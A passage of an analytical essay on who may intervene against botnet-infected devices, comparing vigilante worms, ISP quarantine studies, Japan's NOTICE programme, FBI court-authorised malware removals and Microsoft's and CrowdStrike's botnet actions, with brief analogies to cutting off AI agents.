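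Linux.Wifatch, which became publicly known in 2015, is a better example for the permissive view. It infected home routers and similar devices, removed other malware, closed a common route for intruders, and left a message urging owners to change their passwords and update their devices. Its developers said they wanted to protect the devices, and they published source code. Owners who had used the closed route to manage their devices could no longer do so, but this harm was small compared with Welchia's. An uninvited repair can therefore be fairly gentle, though the owners still had to trust strangers who had appointed themselves to do it.

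The need for trust was more obvious with Hajime, which researchers discovered in 2016. It competed with Mirai for household devices and blocked some of the routes that Mirai used. A message on infected devices presented its author as a "white hat", a hacker with good intentions, who was securing systems. Researchers found no code for attacking anyone, but the author could send new instructions to a network of at least tens of thousands of devices. The protection disappeared when an owner restarted the device. Owners, and anyone the network might attack, bore the risk that the author's intentions would change or that the author would lose control of the network.

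BrickerBot, which appeared in 2017, disabled insecure devices, often permanently. Someone using the name Janit0r claimed responsibility and said the aim was to keep the devices out of botnets like Mirai. Janit0r later claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices, but had more reason than anyone to exaggerate the figure. BrickerBot worked in the limited sense that a destroyed router can't attack anyone. But owners lost their connections and had to repair or replace the equipment, and internet providers had to handle their calls for help.

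BrickerBot damaged devices deliberately, so better programming would not have made the damage more acceptable. The damage is also hard to defend as necessary, because disconnecting a router would have stopped its attacks and left the owner with a working device.

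## Network operators should cut the machine off, not alter it

The customer's internet provider is the obvious party to disconnect an infected router. On this view, it should do so, but only by acting on its own network.

An internet provider can cut off a customer's device without entering it, because the provider already controls the equipment that carries the customer's traffic. Similarly, a company can suspend an AI agent's access to its model without entering the operator's computers. The provider also has a contract with the customer, and *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) points out that it can quarantine customers only if that contract allows it. Few customers read the terms, so this consent is weak, but an anonymous repairer has no consent at all.

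Staying out of the device also avoids the mistakes that worried David Endler in the Kraken case. In *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks*, Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan (2012), who worked for the American provider Comcast, warn that removing malware can cause anything from lost data to a computer that no longer works. They recommend that providers give customers tools and instructions and let them remove the malware themselves. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published their advice as RFC 6561.

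Disconnection is blunter than a repair in one respect. A repair command changes one camera, whereas a quarantine takes the whole household offline.

### How a walled garden works

Most of what researchers know about walled gardens comes from four studies by a group at Delft University of Technology. Each involved a medium-sized European provider, quite possibly the same one, since the release rules were identical in all four.

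The process starts with a report of an infection. The provider in the Mirai study received a daily list of infected addresses from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, and matched each address to a customer. Shadowserver collects the addresses from decoy devices and from servers that stand in for a botnet's command servers. On a typical day, the list held only about a tenth of the infected addresses that Çetin and colleagues could see by watching unused parts of the internet.

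Next, the provider restricts the connection. This provider used a strict walled garden, which blocks almost everything, rather than a "leaky" one, which blocks only destinations known to be malicious. Customers could still reach 41 websites, including security tools, Microsoft's updates, webmail, online banking and a forum for elderly people. The malware could no longer attack anyone or reach its command server.

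When the customer tries to open any other website, they see a page explaining the infection and how to remove it. The provider emails the same text. For Mirai, the advice had to be general because nobody knew which device was infected. A later version asked customers to work out which devices were online, change their passwords, restart them, reset the router, and change its password.

Customers can end the quarantine themselves by submitting a form about the steps they have taken, even if they leave it blank. After two quarantines within 30 days, they have to ask the provider's staff instead, who may ask for evidence such as a virus scan log. Customers who do nothing get their connection back after 30 days.

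### Recommended safeguards

Livingood and colleagues advise providers to combine several kinds of evidence before deciding that a customer is infected, and to protect personal information while collecting it. They recommend against scanning customers' machines for weaknesses, because a scan can crash services or alter data. They prefer that an unsure provider warn the customer rather than wait, since the malware may do damage in the meantime. That advice is sensible for warnings, but a mistaken disconnection harms the customer much more than a mistaken email does.

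The most serious safety problem is with telephone calls, because someone may be talking on an internet telephone, or waiting for a call, when the provider restricts the line. RFC 6561 mentions this danger but sets no rule for emergency calls. M3AAWG, the industry's anti-abuse working group, sets one in the 2015 update to its *Best Common Practices for the Use of a Walled Garden* (2007). Under the update, a walled garden must not interfere with internet telephony, so that people can still call 911, and it must give customers at least a temporary way out to reach emergency services online.

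Both documents also cover how providers should restore a customer's access. M3AAWG says that the rules for cutting customers off and reconnecting them must be clear, and that the notice must include something the customer will recognise, such as an account number, to show that it is genuine. In RFC 6561, Livingood and colleagues recommend that the provider check that a request for release comes from the customer and not from the malware. They also think customers who can't clean a machine themselves should be able to get professional help, and that the provider should not treat this as a chance to sell them something. If a customer keeps refusing to act, the provider may take stronger steps, up to closing the account. Neither document is binding, since RFC 6561 only makes recommendations and M3AAWG's document describes good practice.

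### Whether customers clean their devices

In *Let Me Out!*, Çetin, Altena and colleagues (2018) examined 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 customers between April and October 2017. They counted a customer as clean if no report of the same infection appeared for 30 days after release. By that measure, 73% were clean after their first quarantine.

Two thirds of the customers released themselves from quarantine the first time, and 71% of those were clean, including 4% who later caught the same malware again. Of the customers whom staff released, 75% were clean. Letting customers release themselves therefore seems to have done little harm, although those who asked for help may have had harder infections. But it also let 230 people go back online with the malware still there. Half of them had spent about ten hours or less in quarantine, which protected the malware's victims only briefly.

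Quarantine worked less well in repeat cases. About half of the customers quarantined a second time removed the infection. Those who released themselves without removing it typically left in under four hours, compared with about eight for those who succeeded, which suggests that some had learned how to get out without cleaning up. The provider quarantined three customers seven times each in six months.

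Unlike the other three studies, this one had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many of these customers would have removed the malware anyway.

In the Mirai study, Çetin and colleagues followed 220 customers. They observed 97 whom the provider had already quarantined, and randomly assigned the other 123 to quarantine, an email, or no notice for 14 days. They counted an infection as gone only if it disappeared within those 14 days and stayed away for another 21.

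Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues (2021), in *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, ran a similar trial with 177 customers in the Netherlands in 2019, and asked 95 of them by telephone what they had done. Because of a mail server fault, most of the customers who should have received an email didn't get one, and the researchers had to move them to the group that received no notice.

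The largest of the three studies covered 1,688 customers whose devices were vulnerable but not known to be infected. The devices answered requests from anyone on the internet, so an attacker could use them to amplify a flood of traffic against someone else. Each week the provider worked through a randomly ordered list of these customers. It quarantined some until quarantine was full, emailed others until its staff had enough work, and left the rest alone. Çetin and colleagues treated this as a natural experiment and checked several months later whose devices were still vulnerable.

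| Study | Quarantined | Emailed only | No notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Çetin and colleagues, Mirai infections, 2017–18 | 92% of 40 | 77% of 40 | 74% of 43 |
| Rodríguez and colleagues, Mirai infections, 2019 (survey respondents) | 90% of 39 | 73% of 11 | 51% of 45 |
| Çetin and colleagues, vulnerable devices, 2017 | 87% of 247 | 75% of 169 | 53% of 1,000 |

*Share of customers whose device was clean or no longer vulnerable at the end. The last row leaves out customers who received both kinds of notice, and those in the no-notice group whom the provider had contacted about another problem.*

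Quarantine did best every time. In the first Mirai trial the difference was only a few people, but it was statistically significant: about 37 of 40 quarantined customers got rid of the infection, against 32 of 43 in the comparison group. Half of the quarantined customers' infections were gone within 26 hours, compared with 66 hours for customers who heard nothing. That speed matters as much as the final percentage to the people a botnet is attacking.

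Mirai is held in a device's memory and disappears when the device is turned off, which may explain the high figures for customers without a notice. But reinfection can be quick. When Çetin and colleagues infected real devices in a laboratory, restarted them and put them back online, Mirai returned to most of them within an hour, and to one router in under two minutes. Yet only 5 of the 97 customers in the observed group showed signs of infection again over the following five months, and the researchers could not explain why. Malware that survives a restart would presumably leave fewer customers clean in every group, and it might make quarantine look either more necessary or less effective.

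### What an email can do

The finding that email has no observable effect comes only from the first Mirai trial, and it does not rule out a modest benefit. Three quarters of the customers who received no notice were free of the infection by the end anyway, which left little room for improvement, and the groups of about 40 were too small to reveal a slight difference.

In the study of vulnerable devices, customers who were emailed did much better at fixing the problem than customers who got no notice. The true gap was probably larger than the table suggests, because almost 30% of the customers without notice appeared on the lists only once and the researchers counted them as fixed, when their devices may just have been online briefly. People who were emailed also did better in the 2019 trial, but there were only 11 of them, so this is very weak evidence.

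A provider also has an advantage over the strangers who email server owners, because its customers have usually given it a working address and have some reason to trust it. Email costs little and disconnects nobody. A provider could reasonably try email first if a device is only vulnerable, and quarantine the device immediately if it is attacking people.

### What customers actually did

Of the 50 customers Rodríguez and colleagues interviewed who had received a notice, 12 said they had taken all five recommended steps and 46 had taken at least one. Following more of the steps seemed to improve the chance of success, but the statistical evidence was weak. Receiving a notice at all mattered more than following it closely.

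One reason may be that people found a simpler solution. In the first Mirai study, about four in ten quarantined customers told the provider they had disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who got only an email. About a third had run a virus scan on their computer, which doesn't clean an infected camera. Many of these people still solved the problem, often by unplugging a device, and one customer in the 2019 trial took the device to a recycling centre.

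So a quarantine can end with a household losing the use of a device, as BrickerBot's victims did. But under quarantine the owner decides which device to give up and can plug it in again later.

The owner's decision is not entirely free. When Rodríguez and colleagues asked why people had acted, about half of the quarantined customers said only that they wanted their internet back. Just 11 of the 50 people with a notice mentioned any concern for others. Quarantine works largely because it makes owners bear the consequences of the infection, as the economists' argument about pollution would predict.

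### Devices that have not attacked anyone

Quarantining a customer with a vulnerable device is harder to justify than quarantining one with an infected device, because the first customer has harmed nobody yet and may have chosen the setting that makes the device vulnerable. In the 2017 study, 16% of the customers who received a notice did not want to change their settings. One had paid a technician to set up his modem so he could play games with other people. Another needed the open connection to watch his security camera when he was away, and said closing it would make his house less safe.

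Some customers told the provider that cutting them off was too strong a response to a mere weakness. Çetin and colleagues suggest that providers might not quarantine people who want to keep their settings, and instead ask them to prevent abuse some other way. They also found that customers who needed another quarantine were less likely to fix the problem. By then, most of the remaining customers couldn't or wouldn't change anything, and another disconnection was unlikely to persuade them.

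### Customers who lose their connection

About 10% of the customers in the 2018 study complained about the disruption, and 3% threatened to leave the provider. The angriest were often businesses using a household connection, including shops, restaurants and a small medical clinic. Payment terminals stopped working, and two shopkeepers said they had to close until the connection came back. Several customers calculated their losses and asked the provider to pay.

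The clinic shows that Endler's worry still applies when the intervener stays outside the machine. A provider knows what kind of contract a customer has but doesn't know what depends on the line. The provider in these studies never quarantined customers on business contracts, which protects companies that pay for a business line but leaves their infected devices online. In the first Mirai study, only 58% of infected business customers were clean after two weeks, with no notice from the provider, compared with 74% of the comparable household customers.

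Another drawback is that providers can quarantine customers by mistake. In a few cases, a paid technician visited the customer and found no infection. Çetin and colleagues report that these customers stayed in quarantine longer because the technician had to refer them back to the provider's staff. The provider that had decided they were infected also heard their appeal.

Still, most people seem to accept the procedure. Of the 39 quarantined customers in the 2019 survey, 24 were satisfied that the provider had contacted them in this way. The most common suggestion was a warning before the disconnection, which would let a shopkeeper make other arrangements but would also let the attack run a little longer.

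### Why few providers do it

Only a fraction of internet providers have a walled garden, which costs money to build and run. Helping customers also takes staff time, and 27% of the customers in the 2018 study asked for extra help. The provider in the vulnerable-device study could quarantine only 100 of its roughly two million customers at once, and it kept many of those places for malware infections.

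Providers also have little financial incentive to quarantine infected customers. A provider that does so pays for the work, while most of the benefit goes to strangers on other networks. It also risks losing annoyed customers, who are expensive to replace, to a competitor that leaves infected machines connected. Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may have to make providers partly liable for infected devices on their networks. Providers would then be acting under legal pressure, and their contracts with customers would matter less as a justification.

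A broader study, *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* (Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021), gives some reason to think that the effort would help elsewhere. It tracked Mirai infections at 342 providers in 83 countries from January 2016 to May 2020. Providers with similar numbers of subscribers could differ a thousandfold in their number of infections. The quarter of providers that had been best at reducing other malware on household devices had Mirai infection rates 48% lower than the worst quarter. When providers were ranked by how well they had reduced malware on ordinary computers, the difference was 29%.

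Noroozian and colleagues also looked at blocking the types of connection that Mirai uses to spread, which disconnects nobody and needs no action from the owner. More than three quarters of the providers had become less exposed in this way, but the researchers found no significant effect on infections. They conclude that providers would do better to invest in cleaning up abuse generally.

These correlations don't separate what providers did from what their customers did, and the researchers didn't record which providers used walled gardens. The results fit the view that a diligent provider makes a difference, but the evidence for quarantine itself still comes from a few small studies in one part of Europe.

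### Japan's NOTICE programme

In Japan, the state finds insecure devices and leaves the repair to their owners. Since 2019, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, a government research body, has run a programme called NOTICE that tries common passwords on internet-connected devices in the country. Japan first changed the law to let the institute log in to strangers' devices. If a password works, the institute passes the device's address to the internet provider, which contacts the customer. The customer then has to change the password or replace the device.

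Under NOTICE, the state goes further into a device than a provider running a walled garden would, because it tests the device's password. RFC 6561 advises providers against even scanning for weaknesses. But owners who ignore the message from NOTICE keep their connection and can carry on as before. The programme can also find weak devices before criminals do, whereas a list of infected addresses only identifies devices that are already compromised.

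## The state may reach in with a court's permission

Japan's NOTICE programme only issues warnings, but FBI agents in the United States have changed the machines. The Justice Department holds that they may do so without the owner's consent if a judge has approved the operation. Since 2021 they have done this to email servers, firewalls, home routers and the servers that run ordinary websites.

An FBI agent with a warrant has legal authority that an anonymous repairer lacks, and the owner can find out who was responsible. But the agent still doesn't know what a particular machine is used for, which was David Endler's worry about Kraken. The safety of the operation therefore depends heavily on how little the agents change and how well they have tested the change.

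### The department's reasons

The Record's *FBI, DOJ defend ‘offensive’ actions against Chinese, Russian operations* reports that two officials defended the practice at a security conference after critics questioned its effect on privacy. Adam Hickey of the Justice Department called these "operations of last resort", for cases where sharing information has not been enough to get machines cleaned. Bryan Vorndran of the FBI said the bureau usually publishes warnings with the manufacturer's repair instructions, then contacts victims individually, and seeks a warrant only for the machines that are still infected.

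Hickey also argued that the FBI has to deal with all the machines at once, because if agents knocked on every owner's door, the hackers would notice, change their methods, and keep their access. This argument applies only when someone still controls the malware. It would have been a weak reason to clean up the last million Conficker machines, which the working group had already cut off from the worm's author.

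The department answers privacy critics by saying that a judge limits what the agents may do. Before issuing a warrant, the judge reads an affidavit on how the malware works and how the operation would help. The affidavit usually becomes public later, and the FBI notifies owners itself or through their internet providers. Hickey accepted that touching an innocent person's computer is serious, and compared it to going onto that person's land to collect contraband or rescue a kidnapping victim. Collecting contraband is the closer comparison. Few people would object to the rescue, but it's more reasonable to ask why police collecting contraband didn't speak to the landowner first.

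### Coreflood and written consent

The department was much more cautious about consent when it acted against the Coreflood botnet in April 2011. It sued 13 unidentified people for fraud and illegal interception of communications, and the court allowed it to send a stop command to infected computers in the United States when they requested instructions. The department promised in *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet* that agents would not look at anything stored on the computers. Owners who wanted to keep Coreflood running could opt out.

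The FBI could have deleted the malware too. FBI agent Neumiller (2011) told the court in *Declaration of Briana Neumiller* that Coreflood could uninstall itself on command and undo some of its changes to Windows, and that the FBI had tested this successfully. But the agents gave the victims they could identify a form for authorising the deletion, rather than sending the command to everyone. These victims included three airports, a police department and about 20 hospital or health care companies.

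By June the FBI had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to computers belonging to 24 victims, all of whom had agreed in writing. None reported any harm, according to a court filing described by Krebs on Security (2011). The victims averaged about 800 commands each, so most were probably organisations with technical staff who would have noticed a serious fault. The lack of reported harm is therefore fairly good evidence that the command was safe, although it comes from the FBI.

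The stop command helped even owners who could remove the malware themselves. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Neumiller wrote that because the malware had already stopped running, the staff could investigate and repair the damage without rushing to keep more data from leaking.

How many computers the operation cleaned is less clear. The Justice Department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction* (2011) put the reduction in the American part of the botnet at nearly 90%. It said the botnet shrank because Coreflood could no longer update itself to evade antivirus programs and because owners were removing it after being notified. But the FBI's figures, which Edgar gives as numbers of machines, count daily calls from infected computers. Neumiller noted that computers abroad, which didn't get the stop command, called in more often.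 Some of the American decline may therefore have come from computers that were still infected but had stopped calling in.

The FBI decided in June that monitoring its substitute server was no longer worth the staff time. Turning the server off meant Coreflood would start running again on the computers that still had it, though the criminals had lost the domains they used to control it.

Don Jackson, a security researcher who had helped with the case, said in Dark Reading's *Feds Ready To Take Next Step Of Uninstalling Coreflood Malware* that the government was "light years away" from uninstalling malware without explicit permission. He said this was how it should be, but the FBI uninstalled malware without such permission ten years later.

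### The Exchange operation, from affidavit to notice

In early 2021 hackers broke into tens of thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers and left web shells on them so that they could return even after the owners installed a patch. Microsoft attributed the first attacks to a group it called Hafnium, which it believed was working for the Chinese state. Other groups joined in after Microsoft made the weakness in Exchange public on March 2.

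In March, Microsoft, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published warnings and advice. Owners removed web shells from thousands of computers, but a scan on March 31 found that many of those left by one early group were still there. The Justice Department has said only that "hundreds" remained, and it blacked out the exact number in the court papers released with its *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021).

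In the affidavit, an FBI agent argued that most of the remaining owners were unlikely to remove the web shells themselves, because each one had its own name and location, which made it hard to find, and because some owners lacked the technical ability. The agent relied on training and experience rather than on asking the owners. Breaking Defense's *DOJ Reveals Secret FBI Op To Clean Exchange Servers* (2021) pointed out that it was unclear whether the owners lacked the skill, had ignored the problem or had never heard of it. Those who had never heard of it might have responded to a phone call.

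The FBI agent asked to copy each web shell as evidence and then delete it. The FBI had tested the deletion on its own server, where it affected no other files or services. The bureau had also evaluated the code and briefed an outside expert, though the agent didn't name the expert or report the expert's opinion.

One attachment to the warrant listed the location of each web shell, so the agents had no permission to search for others. Another allowed them to copy and delete the listed web shells but not to copy anything else or change how the servers worked. The agent had asked for 14 days, starting around April 9, and for permission to work at any hour.

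The FBI also asked to keep the operation from the owners until May 9 at the latest, because if the hackers heard about the plan, they could alter the web shells before agents reached them. It needed only a few days. The agents had finished by April 13, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *DOJ Takes Novel Action to Remove State-Sponsored Hacking Group’s Malicious Code* (2021), and the department announced the operation that day.

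The FBI then started notifying the owners. It used an official account to email those with a public contact address, and asked internet providers and similar companies to pass the message on to the others. Some of the notices may have arrived on the same servers the FBI had just entered, since these were email servers.

The Justice Department (2021) said that the operation had not patched the servers or searched for other malware that hackers might have installed. Owners still needed to do both, and an owner who missed the notice could have gone on running a server that was open to attack.

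### Could the FBI have asked first?

Iftimie (2021), in *No Server Left Behind*, thinks this was the first time the department had used criminal law to enter victims' computers on a wide scale to remove or disable malware. In the earlier Coreflood case, the government's servers had only answered computers that contacted them. Iftimie, a former national security official at the department, believes the Exchange operation was justified because many of the remaining victims were thought to be small and medium-sized businesses that could not fend off the hackers, the FBI probably had no reliable way to reach them all quickly, and a judge had reviewed the plan.

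Iftimie also gives the main argument against such operations, which is that police don't usually barge into a crime victim's home with a warrant when they could knock on the door. The FBI evidently had contact details for some of the owners, because it planned to email them afterwards. Vorndran later said it had notified thousands of Exchange victims individually before acting, but the parts of the affidavit that the department released mention only a public campaign. Iftimie's objection is much weaker if the FBI had already written to the owners of these particular servers and received no answer, but the public record doesn't show whether it had.

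### How many owners heeded the Cyclops Blink warning

Russian military intelligence, the GRU, put malware called Cyclops Blink on thousands of firewalls and routers made by WatchGuard and ASUS. Some of the infected WatchGuard firewalls controlled the other devices. Citing the warrant, TechTarget's *How the FBI took down the Cyclops Blink botnet* (2022) reports that the FBI found these controlling firewalls at 26 internet addresses, 13 of them in the United States.

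In March 2022 the FBI copied the malware from the command devices it had identified and removed it. It also closed the connection the GRU had used to manage them, a change an owner could undo by restarting the device. The Justice Department (2022) said that, apart from the malware, the FBI had collected only the devices' serial numbers. The FBI did not touch the thousands of other infected devices, which kept the malware but lost contact with the GRU.

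American and British agencies had warned the public on February 23, and WatchGuard had released tools for finding and removing the malware the same day. According to the warrant, the number of known infected devices worldwide had fallen by only about 39% by March 18.

This supports the department's claim that warnings are not enough, but it may be unfair to ASUS customers. ASUS published its security advice on March 25 and released updated software for the affected devices on April 1 (Shadowserver, 2022). If the FBI's count included ASUS devices, some owners who seemed to be ignoring the warning did not yet have a fix from the manufacturer.

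Shadowserver sent network operators a list of 1,573 probably infected addresses on February 23 and another 673 on March 3. On April 21, two weeks after the department announced the operation, it still reported 511. The FBI had never tried to clean those devices, so the remaining infections don't show that the operation failed, but they do show that cutting off the GRU left most of the repair work to owners. Shadowserver got the data for its first list from someone else, so its figures may not be fully independent of the government's.

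Vorndran said at the conference that warnings and individual notices had reduced the number of victims to about 7–9% of the original total, for both the Exchange servers and Cyclops Blink. That is plausible for Exchange, where owners had cleaned thousands of servers and hundreds remained, but it doesn't fit a 39% fall for Cyclops Blink. Perhaps there he was counting the command devices as a share of all the victims, since the FBI went on to clean those devices.

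### Snake and the argument from secrecy

To justify its Snake operation, the department relied more on the need for secrecy than on the failure of warnings. The FSB, Russia's main security service, had used the Snake malware for almost 20 years to steal information from governments and others, and had infected hundreds of computers in at least 50 countries. The May 2023 warrant covered eight computers in five American states.

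In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for a Warrant*, the FBI agent Taylor Forry explained why the FBI wanted to disable the Snake malware remotely. It planned to act on the infected American computers at the same time as foreign governments dealt with those in their own countries, and it didn't have enough specialists to send to every location at once. If the FBI and its partners disabled the infections one by one, the Russian operators could use the remaining computers to watch how it was done and make Snake harder to remove.

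Secrecy, unlike the shortage of specialists, partly explains why the FBI couldn't ask eight owners to approve a remote command. Snake came with a tool that recorded everything a person typed, so an owner who discussed the plan on an infected computer might have revealed it.

Forry's affidavit also describes how some owners responded when the FBI did ask. Several organisations let agents scan their computers and monitor the infection to find other victims. One allowed a scan but refused the monitoring, and another eventually refused to cooperate at all. The eight computers in the warrant were all in different places from those two organisations' infected machines, so the FBI doesn't appear to have overridden a refusal.

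The FBI's command permanently disabled Snake by overwriting essential parts of it. In the FBI's tests, computers continued to work normally after the command ran. Agents had confirmed that each of the eight computers was infected, two the day before Forry swore the affidavit and three about two months earlier. The command would have had no effect on a computer without Snake.

The warrant did not deal with passwords the FSB had already stolen, which Forry said could let FSB officers back into a cleaned computer. Owners would have to change those passwords themselves after the FBI told them about the infection. The FBI asked to delay that notice for up to 30 days, but said it intended to notify owners as soon as practicable.

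A state agency that decides when to repair infected computers may also get intelligence from them, which gives it a reason to leave the malware in place for longer than the owners would like. According to the affidavit, the FBI had monitored some Snake infections for years, and what it learned helped it identify victims and understand Russian spying. Some owners of the monitored computers had agreed to this, but the FSB was stealing government documents from other computers in the network.

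### From deleting files to changing settings

In January 2024 the FBI deleted malicious files and stolen data from hundreds of routers in homes and small offices. Criminals had infected routers that still used their factory passwords, and the GRU had taken over the network of infected routers for spying. The FBI also changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote management. It temporarily collected routing information, but not the content of communications, to detect any attempt by the GRU to interfere.

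The Justice Department (2024) said it had tested the operation extensively on the relevant routers and that it did not affect their normal functions. But anyone who legitimately managed one of the routers remotely would presumably have lost access, as some owners did with Linux.Wifatch.

Owners could reverse the firewall change through the router's settings page or with a factory reset. A reset also restored the factory password, so an owner who didn't then change it made the router vulnerable again. A reversible repair lets the owner overrule the FBI, but the owner may also undo the protection by accident.

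The main purpose of Operation Masquerade, in April 2026, was to change settings on TP-Link routers. The GRU had altered where the routers looked up internet addresses so that it could send selected people to fake versions of services such as Microsoft Outlook and collect their passwords. The FBI's commands switched the routers back to their internet providers' lookup service, so an owner who had chosen a different one before the attack would have had to set it up again.

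MIT Lincoln Laboratory helped test those commands. The Justice Department said the hijacked routers were in more than 23 states, but did not say how many routers there were.

In November 2026 the authorities again cleaned servers, this time more than 100, and seized American domain names, according to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). Some of the servers hosted ordinary WordPress websites. Criminals had used the servers to spread Gootloader, which had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, and then sold ransomware gangs access to infected computers. Shadowserver worked with internet providers and emergency response teams to find other infected systems and help notify their owners.

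The number of machines has not risen steadily. It has ranged from eight in the Snake case to hundreds of thousands in the Coreflood botnet. In another case, the FBI deleted PlugX, Chinese-backed malware, from more than 4,200 American computers, according to Courthouse News' *DOJ discloses operation that wiped China-backed malware from thousands of US computers* (2025). Government agents have, however, come to do more without asking owners, from pausing malware to deleting it and then to changing a router's settings.

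### The safeguards compared

| Operation | Machines | What changed | Left alone | Testing | Can the owner undo it? | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | Hundreds of thousands in the botnet; about 19,000 uninstall commands | Malware stopped; deleted only with written consent | Stored data | Uninstall command tested on FBI computers | Owners could opt out of the stop command | Directly or through providers |
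| Exchange, 2021 | Hundreds of servers | One group's web shells deleted | Unpatched weakness, other malware | On an FBI server; outside expert briefed | No | By email afterwards, directly or through providers |
| Cyclops Blink, 2022 | Command devices at 26 addresses, 13 in the US | Malware deleted, management connection closed | Thousands of other infected devices | Not described in the announcement | Connection only, by restarting | Attempts before and after |
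| Snake, 2023 | 8 computers | Malware permanently disabled | Other programs and files | Extensive FBI tests | No | Planned for afterwards, with a public notice |
| GRU routers, January 2024 | Hundreds of routers | Files deleted, remote management blocked | Content of users' communications | On the relevant routers | Settings only | Through providers |
| Masquerade, April 2026 | Routers in more than 23 states | Lookup settings reset, intruders' way in blocked | Content of users' communications | On affected models, with MIT Lincoln Laboratory | Yes | Through providers |
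| Gootloader, November 2026 | More than 100 servers | Malware removed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | With Shadowserver's help |

Owners can't reverse most of the deletions, but few would want the malware restored. Reversibility matters more for changes to settings, because an owner may have had a reason for the original choice, and the FBI has given owners a way to undo those changes.

Coreflood is the only case in the table in which the department let owners opt out. The later operations were kept secret, so owners could not object beforehand. The judge who approved the Exchange warrant had the FBI's description of its tests, but no owner could tell the judge about an unusual server or an old program that might malfunction.

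Nearly all the evidence about results also comes from the government. The Coreflood victims who agreed to deletion knew when it would happen and could report problems. For the later operations, the department's assurances rest mainly on advance tests. These are good evidence that a command works on a given model, but they can't show what happened on every machine that received it. A household that never got its provider's message would have had no reason to connect a router fault with the FBI and report it.

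## Private companies may act under government licence

Outside organisations helped with several FBI operations, including those against Coreflood and Gootloader. Some people want companies to have a larger role, proposing operations and helping to carry them out with the state's approval and under its supervision.

Companies often see an attack before the police do, because their products run on the machines under attack. The law firm Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) notes that private firms also hold the vast majority of the world's online infrastructure. Some employ specialists who can dismantle a botnet. But a company that enters a stranger's computer on its own initiative has no more authority than an anonymous repairer. A government licence would give it that authority and give officials a chance to reject a bad plan.

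The state may also have too few people to pursue every criminal group. *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) describes an argument by Tom Uren, a writer for Lawfare, that the FBI can pursue only the highest-priority groups, while the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command concentrate on other threats. Uren thinks private industry could plausibly deal with some of the groups that nobody is pursuing.

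### Microsoft's lawsuits over Citadel and No-IP

Microsoft has been getting permission from civil courts to act against botnets since 2010. In June 2013 it sued the unknown operators of Citadel, malware that recorded what people typed to steal their bank passwords. Microsoft blamed Citadel for losses of more than $500 million. A federal court in North Carolina let the company redirect the botnets' domains to its own servers. When infected computers connected, those servers sent the malware new settings that stopped it from blocking antivirus websites. Microsoft thus changed strangers' computers under a court order, though it altered only the malware.

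Roman Hüssy, who ran the Swiss security project abuse.ch, objected that Microsoft had also seized hundreds of domains he had already taken from the criminals. He had been using them to find infected computers and warn the operators of the affected networks. He thought sending settings to people's computers without their consent broke the law in most countries. An American court could authorise Microsoft to do this in the United States, but Citadel had infected computers all over the world.

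A year later, Microsoft did much more damage without accessing anyone's computer. No-IP, an American company, provides internet names that keep working when a home connection's address changes, so people can reach a security camera or small server from elsewhere. Some criminals used these names to control malware. In June 2014, a federal court in Nevada granted Microsoft's request for control of more than 20 of No-IP's domains before No-IP had a chance to respond.

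Microsoft meant to block the criminals' names and let everyone else's traffic through, but many legitimate users lost service too. No-IP estimated that the disruption affected about four million names belonging to 1.8 million customers. Microsoft blamed a technical error and said the number affected was much smaller. It returned the domains within days, and in a settlement it accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals. No-IP complained that Microsoft had never contacted it, and said it would have blocked the harmful names itself.

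The court had no practical way to test Microsoft's assurance that ordinary customers would be unaffected. No-IP could have challenged the assurance, but had not been told about the case. Judges who approve FBI warrants have the same difficulty.

### Removing software that Sefnit had installed

Microsoft did not need to go to court to deal with the Sefnit malware. In August 2013, the number of people who seemed to be using Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, suddenly rose several-fold. Most of the new users were computers infected with Sefnit, which had installed Tor to communicate. Removing Sefnit left behind a version of Tor that didn't update itself, so any weakness in it would remain.

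From October 2013, Microsoft's security software also removed the copies of Tor that Sefnit had installed. The company reported in January 2014 that it had cleaned about two million computers and that roughly two million more still had that copy of Tor. Many of those probably didn't run Microsoft's security software.

Microsoft could do this because it was the vendor, and owners had agreed in advance by installing its security products or accepting its automatic updates. Their consent was broad, and few of them probably expected it to cover Tor, a legitimate program that some people use to avoid surveillance. Owners who objected could still turn off the updates, which they could not do with an FBI command. A model provider has similar control over an AI agent that depends on its model.

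### Sality

The botnet Sality had been running since 2003 when companies and police acted against it on August 31, 2026. Its operator used infected computers to send spam, steal passwords and cryptocurrency, and flood websites with traffic. The operation ended the operator's control of the infected computers. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike, which did much of the technical work, considers the loss of control permanent.

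The Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes how the partners divided the work. CrowdStrike acted against the botnet itself, working with the authorities. American agencies seized domains in the United States, and police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania took action against other domains in Europe. Shadowserver is working with internet providers and national response teams to find the infected machines and help their owners.

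The computers still have the malware. They now contact CrowdStrike's machines, which lets the company identify them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CrowdStrike also said that Sality had kept spreading without any effort from its operator. Cutting the operator off may therefore not stop new infections, although nobody should be able to give the infected computers orders.

The number of owners involved is uncertain. Europol, the European Union's police agency, said the botnet had given its operator access to as many as a million infected machines at its peak, and linked more than 11 million internet addresses to it over its lifetime (The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026)). Kapko describes the 11 million as devices, but one computer may have used many addresses over 23 years.

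The Sality operation is good evidence that a company can supply skills the police need. It is less useful as a precedent for licensing, because the Justice Department didn't identify the legal authority for CrowdStrike's role when it announced the operation. The department linked the operation to a national cyber strategy published in March, but Europol traced the work back to 2017, long before the White House set up a formal programme for companies.

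### The memorandum of August 12, 2026

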